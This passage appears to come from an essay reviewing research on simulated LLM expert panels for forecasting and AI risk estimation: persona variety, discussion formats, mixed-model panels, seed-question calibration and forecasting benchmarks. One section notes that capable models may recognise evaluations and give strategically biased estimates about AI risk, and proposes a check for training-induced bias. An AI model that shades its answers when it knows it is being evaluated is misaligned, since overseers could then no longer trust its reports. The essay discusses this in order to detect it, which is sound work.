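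If the other four kept their answers, that change alone lowered the mean from $254,000 to $194,000, moving it further from the intended figure. The GPT-5.1 panel also had a lone dissenter, which kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently. When the researchers reworded the question, every panellist in both panels gave a first answer within 6% of $550,000.

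More elaborate personas are unlikely to help much. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how varied their opinions were. Giving the model an occupation in a single sentence produced most of the gain in variety. Adding details such as age, race and location did not consistently help, and reduced variety in some models. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, or making its output more random, made almost no difference. Yao studied opinions, not probabilities, but the result fits the small effect of personas on the estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's study.

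The discussion format also affects how varied the panellists' claims are. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, had groups of five simulated people discuss 40 short news items. Delphi and the nominal group technique, in which everyone repeatedly sees the group's pooled contributions, tended to make participants' claims more alike and narrow their range. Passing contributions from one participant to the next kept the range wider. A wider range is more useful than agreement for a panel meant to find overlooked scenarios.

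Using different models instead of different personas is the obvious improvement, though models trained on similar text will still share some errors. Jackson and colleagues rank comparisons between models above comparisons between prompts in their research priorities. A mixed panel needs protection against weak members. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that equal averaging works well when all the models are strong but becomes fragile when the panel includes unreliable ones. Cooke's method, which weights models by their performance on seed questions, helped most when a model was reliable on some subjects and not on others.

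Seed questions suit models better than people, because a model can answer hundreds of them without tiring. Suppose a model gives 500 separate events a 1% chance each. About five should happen if the model is well calibrated, and about 25 if it underestimates the probability of rare events by a factor of five. Ten questions would be too few to show this difference. The organisers would need questions whose answers became known only after the model was trained, because it might otherwise have learned the answers in training.

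### Forecasting skill and a possible bias about AI

Models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports July 2026 results from a benchmark that compares AI systems with human superforecasters. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

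The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, and that the results are more consistent with matching superforecasters than with beating them. Matching them is still impressive, but superforecasters' own record comes from short-range questions. Cassi's system also searches for current information and combines several models, so its record is weak evidence of how well one model would forecast when playing five experts from a fixed briefing.

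Using a language model to estimate AI risk raises a further problem, because the model belongs to the class of systems it is assessing. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were interested in simulated panels, mainly because suitable human experts are scarce and expensive. Some worried that the method is new and has little evidence to support it. The paper adds that a model's estimates reflect its training and can be manipulated, and that more capable systems may become better at recognising evaluations and give strategically biased answers.

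The tests described so far could easily miss such a bias. A model has no obvious reason to distort its estimate of another agent's Cybench score, and a comparison with human experts can't show who is right about AI risk. A model's estimates could also be biased without any strategic motive, because its developer trained it to sound reassuring or cautious about AI. And if its training text included the XPT's results, it may repeat one group's figure, in which case its agreement with that group would not be independent evidence.

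Organisers could check whether training has biased a model's estimates by asking how much a criminal gang gains from an AI model that can solve a certain task, and how much it gains from a hired person who can solve the same task. The two answers may reasonably differ, since AI is cheaper and easier to copy. But if the answers from one developer's models differ much less than those from human experts and other developers' models, that developer's training is a plausible explanation. This test would not detect a bias that all the models share.

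### Which tasks to give them

Pre-testing questions is the best use, because the organisers don't have to trust any of the numbers. On the ransom question, all five GPT-5.1 panellists noticed the inconsistency in the information sheet, according to the reasoning the model produced before answering. An organiser who had read that reasoning could have fixed the question before any human expert saw it. The final written answers are not enough, since the Opus 4.1 panellists' explanations never mentioned the $165,000 they had started from. For a few dollars, organisers can also try a question in percentages and in odds, or with different baselines. If the answers change a lot, the wording is worth testing on people, who may react differently.

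Models can also suggest scenarios and arguments that a panel has missed. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes only a few minutes, so it is worth asking. Yao found that separate answers, repeated follow-up questions and group discussions produced largely different opinions, so it makes sense to use all three. The human panel should write its own list first, because seeing the model's list may lead it to the same well-known scenarios.

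Using language models to fill in a large risk model is harder to justify, but sometimes there is no practical alternative. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates, far more than its human panel could provide. A single cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. This is much better than no review, but a reviewer who sees a number first may anchor on it. A better check would be to have several experts estimate a random sample of the quantities without seeing the simulated estimates. If the simulated estimates in the sample are typically half as high as the experts', the rest are probably too low by a similar factor.

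Simulated panels should not replace people in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The available tests cover benchmark scores and agreement with human panels, and agreement was weakest where the panels had to extrapolate furthest. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust an automated estimate even if it is accurate, and they recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight. Models can help organisers decide which questions need that oversight. Lorenz and Fritz find that disagreement between models and the spread of answers before feedback are better signs of uncertainty than the spread in the final round. An organiser who can afford human experts for only ten questions out of a thousand should probably choose mostly those that affect the total most and on which the models disagree most, plus a few on which all the models agree, in case they share the same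 mistake.
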